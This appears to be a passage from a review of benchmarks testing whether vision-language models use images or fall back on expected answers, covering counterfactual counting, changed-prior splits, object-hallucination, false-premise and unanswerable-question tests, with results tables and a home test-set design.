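Even this test can't show that a model given the right image ignored it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that this can't be observed from a single reply, so researchers infer it by comparing replies with and without the image. If the replies match, the model may have ignored the image, or it may have used the image and reached the answer it would have guessed anyway. Telling these apart requires images for which the likely guess is wrong.

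### Changing the image so that the answer changes

Goyal and colleagues' VQA v2 dataset was an early attempt to test whether a model's answers depend on the image. It pairs photographs so that the same question has a different correct answer for each. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both, so it can't get both right.

Pairs are a strong test if a model must get both answers right to earn a point, because a model that ignores images would then score zero. The usual method averages over single questions, so a model can still get half the marks by guessing. Agrawal and colleagues found that a question-only network scored 43.01% on VQA v2, only about five points below its 48.23% on the older dataset. They point out that training and test questions in VQA v2 have similar answer frequencies, so guessing the common answer still raises a model's score.

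Photographs of ordinary scenes rarely contradict strong expectations, so researchers have started editing them. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (May 2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues used an image generator to draw well-known animals and add one leg to each. They discarded poor images by hand, which left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also added a stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, removed stars from flags, and altered chessboards and other familiar patterns. They asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

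Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all identified the subjects and counted correctly on every unaltered image in a preliminary check. On the full test of altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05% overall and 2.12% for the animals.

Of the models' answers, 75.70% were the specific wrong answer that Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge, such as four legs for a five-legged dog. This is stronger evidence of reliance on language priors than low accuracy alone, which could mean that the models count badly, because miscounting would produce more varied errors. The vision encoders also seem to capture the extra legs, since a simple classifier trained on their output scored 95.26% on the leg-counting images. Misreading does play some part, though. People under a time limit scored from about 45% to 96% on the benchmark, so some of the images are hard.

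*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses an easier test to rule out poor counting as an explanation for wrong answers. It has 554 pairs of images, each with one normal image and one showing an unusual number of some clearly visible part, such as four ears on a rabbit. Most of the counts are small. A majority vote among 25 people, who saw each image for a few seconds, was right for 97.5% of the altered images, though a typical individual may have done worse.

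Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. They gave the usual count for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong count for only 11.4%. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (July 2026) used its own edited counting images and found a larger drop for GPT-5.

| Test of counting | Model | Normal images correct | Altered images correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
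| *Seeing What Is Actually There* | GPT-5 | 93.2% | 15.1% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | People (majority vote) | 98.9% | 97.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the best score on normal images but did worse on the altered ones than two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). So a high score on normal images does not reliably predict how well a model will do on unusual ones. Alzahrani and colleagues measured these scores with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four of the open-weight models raised accuracy on altered images by only 3.8 percentage points on average.

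The models were far worse at spotting missing parts than extra ones. When an edit removed a part, they gave the usual count 64–67% of the time, compared with 22–36% when an edit added parts. This is the more worrying direction for a household robot, because a stove is much more likely to lose a knob than to grow one. (Tests that remove whole objects raise further problems, which the next section covers.)

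Results also vary by subject. GPT-5 answered correctly for 85.1% of the altered industrial images in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, but only 31.5% of the altered medical images.

### Recognising the object and then guessing

These tests catch a slightly different fault from the language prior. The question "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't identify the animal, so a model that gives the usual number for a chicken must have used the image to recognise the chicken. It then seems to answer from what it knows about chickens instead of counting the legs.

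Alzahrani and colleagues tested this by replacing the subject's name in their questions with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot". Accuracy hardly changed. They then blurred everything except the parts to be counted, which made the animal harder to recognise, and accuracy rose by 4.3 points. Accuracy rose much more, from 17.05% to 38.14%, when Vo and colleagues removed or changed the background. Both results suggest that recognising a familiar subject encourages the usual answer, but the two studies' edits differ too much to show why one improvement was larger.

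Wording still has some influence. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name on the altered image, accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points.

Either way, the answer misleads anyone who relies on it, but the distinction affects how to interpret a test. A model that always points out when the image is missing would pass every test that removes the image, yet it could still report four legs on a five-legged dog. A model that fails on five-legged dogs may still use the image properly when asked about the colour of the dog's collar.

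### Scores for newer models

Scores on Vo and colleagues' test have risen since 2025, but unevenly. ByteDance's *Seed2.0* release page lists 77.4% for the company's own Seed2.0 Pro, 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, 28% for GPT-5.2 and 21.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. The page doesn't describe how ByteDance ran the test, so small differences from the 2025 scores mean little. But the gap between 77.4% and 21.4% is too large to dismiss, and it shows that vision-language models don't inevitably fail this way.

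However, a higher score may reflect practice at a particular task. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes training the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on simple computer-drawn animals with varying numbers of legs. The model's score on the animal part of Vo and colleagues' test rose from 0% to as much as 34.6%, but its gains on the other parts were smaller and less consistent. A developer that trains a model on altered animals could therefore raise its published score without making it much better at noticing that a user's stove is missing a knob.

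*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) has the opposite problem. The researchers generated images of unusual objects, such as a five-legged chair, and tested six models, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5, which counted the unusual parts correctly only 14–26% of the time. But the researchers had kept only the questions that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong. If that model had answered 90% of the original questions correctly, the published test would contain only the other 10%. The scores show that failures can still be found and that different models often share them, but not how common they are.

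Results for the strongest models of late 2026 mostly concern ordinary images. On Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark* in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 92.3% and GPT-6.2 Sol 88.3%. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (September 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 55 vision benchmarks and found that it approached or matched the best available reference results on several tasks. Claude Sonnet 5's drop from 96.9% to 47.5% suggests that these models may do worse on altered images than on ordinary ones, although better vision should reduce the errors caused by misreading altered images.

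The error rate on altered images is also almost no guide to the error rate in a normal home, because things like five-legged dogs are rare. When a photograph of a dog is unclear, "four" is an excellent guess. The models' answers on the edited images are still mistakes, since those images are clear enough that people have little need to guess. But to estimate the error rate in a home, a tester would need to know how often the correct answer there differs from the model's default answer.

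### Changing which answers are common

Agrawal and colleagues created two datasets, VQA-CP v1 and v2 (CP stands for "changing priors"), by dividing the photographs and questions from the two versions of the original VQA data differently between training and testing.

Questions with the same opening words and the same answer went into the same group. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" would share a group if the answer to both was "white", but a question about a black dog would go in another group. Each group then went entirely into either the training set or the test set. The procedure was also meant to include the words needed for the test somewhere in training, so that a model could learn what "black" means from other questions. About a third of the data ended up in the test set.

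In VQA-CP v1, the most common answer to questions about which sport a picture shows is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. The photographs are of the same general kind in both sets, but a model that learns the usual answer to each kind of question will be wrong at test time.

Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested several models on the original division and on the new one. The scores below are for version 1.

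| Model | Original division | VQA-CP v1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most common answer for the opening words | 35.13% | 8.39% |
| Network given only the question | 48.23% | 20.16% |
| Basic network given question and image | 54.40% | 23.51% |
| Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) | 55.86% | 26.88% |
| Winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge (MCB) | 60.97% | 34.39% |

Every model lost more than 25 points. Even the 2016 winner, which had the best score on both divisions, lost almost half its accuracy. The basic network scored only about three points higher than the network with no image, so most of its remaining correct answers probably didn't depend on the image. The results for version 2 were similar, with the 2016 winner falling from 59.71% to 36.33%.

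The drop isn't a direct measure of how a system would perform in a new home. Blue plates may be more common there than in the training data, but the training data will normally have included some. VQA-CP is a much harsher test, because no question opening is paired with the same correct answer in both training and test. In version 1, for example, questions beginning "Is there a" tend to be answered "no" in training and "yes" in the test. From such training data, a model could reasonably learn that "yes" is never the right answer to that kind of question.

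A good score on VQA-CP doesn't prove that a system uses the image either. Someone who knows how the test works could build a system that avoids the common training answer, replying "yes" whenever training favoured "no". It would do well on those questions without using the photographs, which is a reason to be cautious about methods developed specifically to score well on the test.

### Separating recognition from answering

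Agrawal and colleagues also designed Grounded Visual Question Answering (GVQA), a model whose structure makes the usual answer harder to learn. GVQA builds on SAN, which uses the question to focus on certain parts of the image, but GVQA splits the work between separate components.

For the question "What color is the dog?", the component that examines the image receives "dog" but not the opening words "what color". It finds the relevant part of the photograph and scores about 2,000 possible concepts, such as "black", "dog" and "furry". Another component receives the full question without the image and predicts the kind of answer required, which here is a colour. A final component combines the two results and picks "black", the colour that the image component recognised. The image component can't easily learn that questions about colour usually have the answer "white", because it never receives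 the words that show a question is about colour.

GVQA handles yes/no questions differently. For "Is the person wearing shorts?", it extracts the word "shorts" and checks whether its image component has recognised shorts.

GVQA scored 39.23% on VQA-CP v1, against 26.88% for SAN, and 31.30% against 24.96% on version 2. Almost all of the improvement came from yes/no questions:

| Questions in VQA-CP v1 | SAN | GVQA |
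| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no | 35.34% | 64.72% |
| Number | 11.34% | 11.87% |
| Other | 24.70% | 24.86% |

So the separation barely helped with questions about colours, objects or numbers, the questions that best illustrated the idea. Experiments with individual components are consistent with this. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the component that extracts a word such as "shorts" with an ordinary network that learned from the whole question, the overall score fell to 27.28%, about the same as SAN's. Giving the image component the full question lowered the score less, to 33.55%.

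GVQA scored lower than SAN on the original division, where guessing the usual answer helps (51.12% against 55.86%). That is a reasonable trade-off if the system will be used somewhere with different usual answers, but a poor one otherwise. GVQA's mistakes are easier to trace, though, because a developer can check whether the image component recognised the wrong colour or the other component selected the wrong kind of answer.

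Someone choosing a commercial model can't repeat the VQA-CP experiment, since it requires control over the training data. They can approximate it by collecting questions from the place where the system will work and scoring those with usual answers separately from those with unusual ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 95% of white plates right but only 60% of blue ones. The blue plates may just be harder to see, so the tester should also ask about them without the photograph. If the model answers "white" without the photograph, and most of its mistakes with the photograph are also "white" rather than "green" or "grey", it is probably relying on what plates usually look like.

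## Testing with questions about objects that are not there

If a photograph of a kitchen contains no kettle, a tester knows in advance the correct answer to a question about the kettle. The tester can ask "Is there a kettle?", which prompts the model to check, or "Where is the kettle?", which assumes that there is one. The choice of object matters as much as the wording, because a model that would never report a giraffe in a kitchen may well report a kettle. Since 2023, researchers have moved from absent objects picked at random to lookalikes and objects edited out of the photograph, which are much harder for models.

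### Yes-or-no questions

Early tests asked models to describe a photograph and counted the objects they invented. The results depended heavily on how the request was worded. When researchers asked LLaVA, an early open-weight model, for a "brief description" instead of a "short caption", the share of mentioned objects that were invented rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed asking about one object at a time. Its test, POPE, uses 500 photographs from COCO, a public collection in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object. Each photograph comes with three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, all of the form "Is there a chair in the image?"

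POPE has three versions, which differ only in how they pick the absent objects. The table shows the accuracy of two models from 2023.

| Version | Absent objects | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Any kinds that the photograph lacks | 88.73% | 54.43% |
| Popular | The most common kinds in COCO that it lacks | 81.37% | 52.43% |
| Adversarial | The kinds that most often appear alongside what it does show | 74.37% | 50.77% |

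The adversarial version might ask about a mouse when the photograph shows a keyboard and a laptop but no mouse. It is the hardest version because these models tended to invent objects that were common in COCO, which also supplied much of their training data, or that usually appeared with the objects in view. This resembles the five-legged dog problem, since the scene suggests the wrong answer as much as the question does.

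LLaVA scored near 50% because it answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions. POPE's main score, F1, partly hides this. It combines precision *P*, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall *R*, the share of present objects that get a "yes":

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 67%, even though it is wrong about every absent object. Accuracy on absent objects is therefore worth checking separately when the concern is invented objects.

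POPE's labels also contain many errors. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel all 500 photographs. Of the questions originally labelled "yes", 9.3% were labelled wrongly and 13.8% were ambiguous. Of those labelled "no", 1.7% were labelled wrongly and 4.3% were ambiguous. For example, the original labellers had called a scooter a motorcycle and missed people standing behind glass.

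These label errors limit what a POPE score can show. A model that answered every clear question correctly would score about 94.5% on the original labels if it matched them on every ambiguous question, and about 85.5% if it matched them on none. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B, already score within that range, at 88.8% and 89.1%. *SpecLook* (2026), published in November, tests the effect of the errors more directly. After a single view of the image, its system, built on small open-weight models, gave 234 POPE answers that the original labels counted as wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of those answers were right and 41 were removed as ambiguous, which brought the system's single-view accuracy to 98.0%.

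POPE can therefore still expose a very poor model, but it is no longer of much use for comparing good ones. The corrections also suggest that questions about lookalikes would make a harder test. Most of the wrong "yes" labels were on lookalikes, such as the scooter, and models often made the same mistake as the labellers. On the random version, relabelling raised InternVL2.5-26B's count of wrong "yes" answers from 60 to 111.

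### Questions that assume the object is there

Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, found that only about 0.4% of the questions in existing VQA datasets had an answer such as "none", "nobody" or "nowhere". They generated 29,500 more such questions, such as "Where is the spoon in the picture?" for a picture with no spoon.

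ChatGPT picked the absent objects. It was given a photograph's caption and a list of the objects in it, and it named other objects that were closely related, loosely related or unrelated to the scene. It then rewrote a question template for each one. Human checkers judged about 92% of a sample of 150 questions to be valid. When ChatGPT instead wrote whole questions in one step, only about half were valid, and some were about objects that were in the picture.

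All ten models tested, none newer than 2023, scored below 10% on questions whose right answer was "none" or similar. Models trained on VQA data did worst when the absent object was closely related to the scene. However, the exact-match scoring exaggerates the failure because it gave no credit for answers such as "There is no spoon in the picture". Accepting any word from a list of negatives raised the best model's score on the new questions from 4.0% to 17.9%, which is still very low.

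Newer models often reject a false premise when they can answer in their own words, but the question format makes a large difference. In *MMOOC*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in July with false-premise questions in three formats. Each score below averages how often a model declined and how well its explanation fitted the image.

| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open answer |
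| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-26B | 66.3% | 28.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 65.3% | 32.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 24.8% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.8% | 5.3% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.0% | 14.3% | 6.5% |

Of the 18 models, 16 had their lowest score on multiple choice, perhaps because a list of options implies that one of them is right. The questions may also have differed between formats.

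Zhu and colleagues also included questions that contain a misleading detail but still have an answer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 21.8% on these in the open format. Accepting false premises therefore can't be the whole explanation for its low scores, and a test without answerable questions would have missed this. (The next section deals with unanswerable questions more generally.)

### Lookalikes with and without a false premise

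In *PVFH-Bench* (October 2026), Wang, Cui and colleagues combined questions about absent objects with images containing similar ones. PVFH stands for "premise-induced visual fixation hallucination", in which the question leads a model to treat the similar object as the absent one. They took the idea from the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who showed in 1975 that a question that presupposes an object can make people more likely to say later that they saw it.

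The test uses 258 COCO photographs. For each one, the model Qwen3.5-Plus chose a clearly visible object and a similar-looking object of a different kind that is not in the picture. In one photograph, for example, a man on a bench holds a newspaper, and the absent object is a magazine. A separate step added another absent object, chosen without regard to whether it looked like the visible one. Each photograph then got four questions (the umbrella below is an invented example).

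| Question | Correct response | Published average | Ten models in default mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Is the newspaper in the image?" | Yes | 97.4% | 97.2% |
| "Is the magazine in the image?" | No | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| "Is the umbrella mainly in the upper half or the lower half?" | There is no umbrella | 72.8% | 71.9% |
| "Is the magazine mainly in the upper half or the lower half?" | There is no magazine | 43.5% | 45.2% |

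The published averages include results from ten models in their default mode and reruns of five of them with step-by-step reasoning, so the last column averages only the ten default results. On the hardest question, scores ranged from 1.9% for Gemma-3-4B to 74.8% for Qwen3.5-Plus. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B both scored 58.1%, compared with about 89% on POPE.

Pairing the questions separates the possible causes of error. Both magazine questions concern the same absent object in the same photograph, so an unclear picture or an unfamiliar object can't explain the 34-point drop in accuracy between them. The difference is that one is about whether the magazine exists and the other assumes that it does. The umbrella and magazine location questions make the same assumption in the same words, so the 29-point difference between them comes from the choice of object. Without the pairs, a low score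 on the last question could mean only that the models can't tell newspapers from magazines.

The two difficulties also seem to reinforce each other. If they were independent, a model that correctly rejected 80% of lookalikes and 80% of false premises would get 64% on the combined question. Multiplying the two scores for each of the ten models gives an expected average of 56%, but the actual average is 45%. The two best models, Qwen3.5-Plus and Seed-2.0-Lite, score almost exactly as expected. The other eight score 7 to 20 points lower than expected, which suggests that a question that assumes there is a magazine makes them more likely to accept the newspaper as one.

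Part of the 34-point fall may instead come from the forced choice in the location questions, which offer two options that are both wrong. "Is the magazine in the image?" has an easy correct answer, "no". An open question such as "Where is the magazine?" would show how much of the fall comes from the forced choice.

The labels are more reliable than POPE's. In a human check, 113 of 114 objects labeled absent were in fact absent, and the human grading matched the automatic grading on 95.5% of 200 replies. When GPT-5.4-mini regraded the replies, the average score on the hardest question fell only slightly, to 42.4%. Seed-2.0-Lite's score fell from 68.6% to 54.3%, because it often denied that the object was there and then gave a location anyway. A robot's software might read only the location in such a reply, even though a person might understand it.

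Qwen3.5-Plus, which ranked first, may also have had an advantage because it chose the lookalikes. It still ranked first under the other grader, but regrading can't show whether the examples it chose were easier for it. The ten models include none from OpenAI or Anthropic, and only small open-weight models from Google.

### When step-by-step reasoning makes the answer worse

Wang and colleagues also tested five models with step-by-step reasoning, which lowered their average accuracy on the lookalike location question from 60.9% to 40.2%. Qwen3.5-Plus had the largest drop, from 74.8% to 36.8%. Reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the existence question about lookalikes (80.6% to 84.1%) and on false premises about unrelated objects (81.4% to 87.2%), but lowered it from 58.1% to 40.3% when a question combined a lookalike with a false premise.

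Their explanation is that the model treats finding the object as its task and then looks for something that fits. In the newspaper example, Qwen3.5-Plus first described "a newspaper or a large magazine", then answered "the lower half" without mentioning the uncertainty. Another question was about a licence plate in a scene with only street and rental signs. The model wrote that there was no licence plate, then continued, "But I have to answer the question", and gave the position of a sign.

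More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' errors on the lookalike location question involved a lookalike that the same model had correctly called absent when asked directly. An automatic classifier attributed most of these errors to the model treating the visible object as evidence for the absent one. This fits the explanation, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. The reasoning versions of the two Qwen3-VL models were also trained separately, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

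Alzahrani and colleagues found that more reasoning brought a small gain on altered counting images, so it isn't always harmful. The danger seems greatest when the question assumes the thing that most needs checking. A system that answers "Is there a magazine?" as a separate question before trying to locate one could avoid many of these errors.

### Objects removed from the photograph

Removing an object from a photograph leaves the rest of the scene in place. *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used such images, including a tennis game with the ball removed. The original photograph serves as a comparison, because the model's answer should change when the object is gone.

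*BEAF* (2024) scores models on these before-and-after pairs. Answering "yes" before the removal and "no" after it counts as true understanding. Giving the same answer both times counts as stubbornness, and getting both wrong counts as ignorance. A fourth measure, indecision, tracks changes in answers about objects that are still there. If removing the kettle changes a model's answer about the toaster, the model may be guessing, or the edit may have damaged the picture.

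Editing an object out of a photograph can leave a smudge that reveals the edit, or leave a second object of the same kind, such as another cup. In *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (September 2026), Guo, Fayyaz and Peng therefore checked by hand that no object of the same kind remained in their main test images. They asked questions such as "What color is the dog?" about pairs of photographs, one with the dog and one without. Across both kinds of image, Qwen3-VL-30B answered 66.8% of the questions correctly on one set of pairs and 83.4% on another. A model that always assumed the object was there could score at most 50%.

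The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the same model's internal signals. It was 98.5% accurate at detecting whether the object was present, so the model may hold information about missing objects that it doesn't use in its answers. However, the classifier could have partly learned to recognise edited images, and it was less reliable on the second set. When it flagged an object as absent, the researchers told the model to check for the object before answering. This raised accuracy to 89.0% on the first set and 95.6% on the second.

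### Missing parts of familiar objects

In *MissingBench-Verified* (July 2026), Guo, Qian and colleagues removed parts that people expect an object to have, such as the engines of an aeroplane, from photographs. They collected 118 photographs by hand, edited most of them with Google's Nano Banana 2 and the rest with an eraser tool, and discarded poor results. The model had to classify each part as clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

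Ten models were right on 93–98% of the original photographs and 44–75% of the edited ones. The table also shows results from when the researchers told the models, before or after their first answer, that an object detector had not found the part. The detector was simulated and always right.

| Model | Original | Part removed | Detector result given first | Detector result given after an answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
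| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 44.1% | 57.6% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 94.1% | 48.3% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 57.6% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 75.4% | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| Average of all ten | 95.1% | 56.2% | 65.9% | 64.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest accuracy on edited images, but it called the missing part "clearly visible" in only 16.1% of cases, less often than the other nine models. Its most common mistake was answering "hard to see" (39.8%). Qwen 3.5 Flash answered "clearly visible" in 51.7% of cases. For a robot that moves closer when something is hard to see, Claude's errors would probably be less dangerous than Qwen's, even though the test counts both answers as equally wrong.

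The detector result helped by about nine points on average, but the effect ranged from a small loss to a gain of about 25 points. Guo, Qian and colleagues interpret the weak response as a sign that the false belief is deeply embedded. But real detectors often miss things, so it is also reasonable for a model not to rely on them fully. A fairer test would include wrong detector results, to show whether a model weighs the evidence or just follows it.

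Tools for cropping the image and adjusting its contrast gave gains of about five points or less in the three models tested. One model zoomed in on an aeroplane with no horizontal stabiliser, and its response attributed the missing part to the crop. Changing GPT-5.2's reasoning effort didn't improve its score, which was 65.3% with no reasoning and 57.6% at the highest setting, a difference small enough to be chance.

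Ordinary object detectors made different errors. They search for a named object and report a score, and a score above a threshold counts as a detection. At its usual threshold, OWLv2 was right on 83.8% of the edited photographs but found the part in only 47.4% of the originals. With a lower threshold, it found 80.5% of the parts but was right on only 41.5% of the edited photographs. It began to confuse similar things, such as a drinking fountain's water outlet and its drain hole. At its usual threshold, another detector, YOLOE, missed 92% of the parts that were present.

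Replacing a vision-language model with a detector wouldn't solve the problem. Averaged over original and edited photographs, the ten vision-language models scored 71–85%, while OWLv2 scored 65.7% with its best threshold. A detector could still be useful as a check. Detectors tend to miss objects that are present, while vision-language models tend to report objects that are absent, so a disagreement between the two could signal that the robot should look again.

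The test shows that capable models make these errors, but it doesn't measure how common the errors are in practice. With only 118 images, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The researchers chose the photographs selectively, and an image editor may leave traces that affect the answers. The models tested are also older than the strongest ones of December 2026.

### A test set for one home

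Someone choosing a system for a particular home can avoid most of the editing problems by moving the objects themselves. The tester photographs a room with the camera the robot or phone will use, removes one object, and photographs the room again from the same position. Each scene then supplies four kinds of object, as in this invented kitchen.

| Object | Example | "Is there …?" | "Where is …?" |
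| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present | A kettle on the counter | "Yes" | "On the counter" |
| Absent but usual in the room | A toaster, when there is none | "No" | "I can't see a toaster" |
| Lookalike | A phone, when only a TV remote is there | "No" | "I can't see a phone" |
| Removed | The kettle, after someone has taken it away | "No" | "I can't see a kettle" |

Two people should agree on the correct answers before the test and drop any question they can't settle, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Removable parts of household items, such as a stove knob or a bottle cap, make good additional cases. The "Where is" questions should not include a list of places to choose from.

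Every question needs a fresh conversation, because an earlier "no" could give away the later answer. The prompt and the reasoning setting should match those of the finished system. A reply passes if it makes clear, in any wording, that the object isn't visible. A reply that says the object isn't there but still gives its location should fail if software will act on the location.

Evaluators should report eight separate scores, one for each combination of object type and question form, because a single average could hide a serious weakness. If a model does well on "Is there a phone?" but badly on "Where is the phone?", the false premise in the second question is probably the cause. If it fails both, it may be mistaking the remote for a phone. Questions about objects that are present show whether the model is passing the other tests by denying that anything is there.

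A test needs many scenes to show that errors are rare. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. A model that makes no errors about removed objects in 50 varied scenes could therefore still have an error rate of nearly 6%. At that rate, a robot that looks for objects many times a day could make several false reports a week.

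## Getting a system to decline questions the image cannot answer

One remedy for a system that answers questions about absent or hidden things is to make it decline them. Zhang and colleagues posed this problem in 2023 with indoor robots and assistants for visually impaired people in mind. In their scheme, a system first accepts or rejects each question, then answers only those it accepts.

### Unanswerable questions that fit the scene

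Earlier test sets often paired photographs with questions at random, which tends to produce obvious mismatches, such as a question about a surfboard for a picture of an office. Zhang and colleagues wanted questions closer to what a person might ask, so they generated candidates in two ways, using photographs and questions from an existing dataset, GQA.

One method of finding questions that an image cannot answer used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. For each photograph, CLIP ranked the questions written for other photographs. A sample from the 2,500 best matches became candidates for a hard subset, and the 50 worst matches became candidates for an easy one. The researchers left out questions such as "Are there any cups?", because "no" is always a valid answer.

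The other way was to edit a question that the photograph could answer. Replacing the object with a random one gave an easy subset, while changing only an adjective or swapping a word such as "left" for "right" gave a hard one, with questions such as "Which kind of small device is pink?"

Eight people with experience in vision-and-language research then checked the candidates and discarded the ambiguous ones. The finished test set, RGQA, has 29,046 unanswerable questions and 26,591 answerable ones.

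### Accuracy against false acceptance

The systems in this study are mostly classifiers that score each answer on a fixed list. They reject a question if the highest score is below a threshold (the next section covers how to choose one). Two numbers describe the result:

accuracy = answerable questions accepted and answered correctly / all answerable questions

false acceptance rate = unanswerable questions accepted / all unanswerable questions

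Lowering the threshold for accepting a question raises both accuracy and false acceptance. Plotting the first against the second for every threshold gives a curve, and a larger area under it means a better trade-off. The area can't exceed the system's full accuracy, which is its accuracy when it accepts every question. A system that accepted questions at random would have an area of half its full accuracy.

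LXMERT, a 2019 model, has a full accuracy of about 60% on RGQA, so its area would be about 30 if it accepted questions at random and 60 if it accepted them perfectly. When its own confidence determined which questions it accepted, its area averaged 42.6 across the four subsets. Zhang and colleagues' best method raised that to 53.5.

### Training on mismatched pictures and questions

Unanswerable questions are expensive to collect for training, so Zhang and colleagues made substitutes by pairing each photograph with a question from another. They inspected 100 of these pairs and found that 77 were unanswerable. Some of the others presumably had questions that apply to many pictures.

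For an ordinary question, training pushes the score of the correct answer towards 1 and all other scores towards 0. For a mismatched pair, it pushes every score towards 0. This is possible because the classifier scores each answer separately instead of using a softmax.

Random pairs rarely teach a model to notice small mismatches, so the researchers also mixed image regions. LXMERT receives a photograph as a set of detected objects. During training, the researchers replaced some of these with objects from another photograph and lowered the target score for the correct answer in proportion. If 10 of 40 objects remained, the target fell from 1 to 0.25, because the object needed to answer the question was less likely to be there.

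Finally, they combined models trained in these two ways into an ensemble by multiplying their scores. If one model gives "red" a score of 0.9 and another gives it 0.4, the combined score is 0.36. A low score from one model can therefore be enough for the ensemble to reject a question.

Random pairing accounted for most of the gain, raising the average area from 42.6 to 52.7. Mixing brought it to 53.3 and the ensemble to 53.5. None of these methods lowered accuracy on answerable questions. Results differed widely between the subsets. The table shows how many unanswerable questions LXMERT accepted when its threshold was set to keep 95% of its full accuracy.

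| RGQA subset | Using LXMERT's own confidence | With the ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question from another photograph, poor match | 76.3% | 0.4% |
| Question from another photograph, good match | 78.9% | 42.8% |
| Object replaced | 61.8% | 22.4% |
| Adjective or spatial word changed | 85.1% | 73.0% |

The 78.9% means that a developer willing to lose only one in twenty of LXMERT's correct answers would still have to let it answer 79 of every 100 unanswerable questions of that kind. Training almost eliminated the problem for obvious mismatches but did little for questions with one wrong detail. A robot that rejects "Where is the surfboard?" in a kitchen could still accept "Where is the red kettle?" when the only kettle is blue. People also found the two hard subsets more difficult, but they did much better on them than the ensemble did.

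These earlier models can't explain why they reject a question. Current vision-language models can, for example by writing that the kettle is blue, but the question is whether they do so without being prompted to.

### Tests that give answerability away

Several test sets contain unanswerable questions for models that write their answers. *UNK-VQA* (2023) has about 10,000 altered examples. Some have an altered image, for instance with an object masked, and others have a question with details added or removed. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2024) introduced MM-UPD, a multiple-choice test with three parts. The correct answer is missing from the options in 820 questions, the options don't fit the question in 919, and the question doesn't fit the image in 356.

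*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,158 open-ended questions, and the 28 models tested refused only 21.3% of them on average. This low rate overstates the problem because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. About a third of the questions are also subjective or philosophical, such as whether a scene evokes the interconnectedness of living things, and a model can reasonably discuss those.

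They also found that adding random noise to the images generally made models refuse less often, while reducing the contrast had mixed effects. This matters more for cameras in homes than the previous result, because a grainy picture doesn't reliably make a model more cautious.

Another weakness is that the way a test is built can reveal which questions are unanswerable. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, checked for this by training a small classifier to predict answerability from the question text alone (with any answer options) or from the image alone. Neither input should be enough to predict answerability if the test requires comparing the question with the image.

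| Test | Predicted from the text alone | Predicted from the image alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MM-UPD | 90.2% | 54.4% |
| TUBench (photographs, tables, geometry and code) | 68.7% | 60.9% |
| UNK-VQA | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| VAD-R (He and Chen's own) | 48.2% | 47.6% |

The overall figures average over some extreme cases. TUBench makes table questions unanswerable by blanking out cells, and the classifier spotted these from the image alone 99.7% of the time. In MM-UPD's missing-answer part, it was right 99.8% of the time from the text alone. The 98.1% for options that don't fit the question is less of a flaw, since anyone can see that mismatch without the picture.

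Such clues are most harmful when developers train a model on a test's examples, because the model can learn to recognise the editing. A model that has not been trained on those examples has less opportunity to exploit the clues.

### Asking directly and asking about answerability

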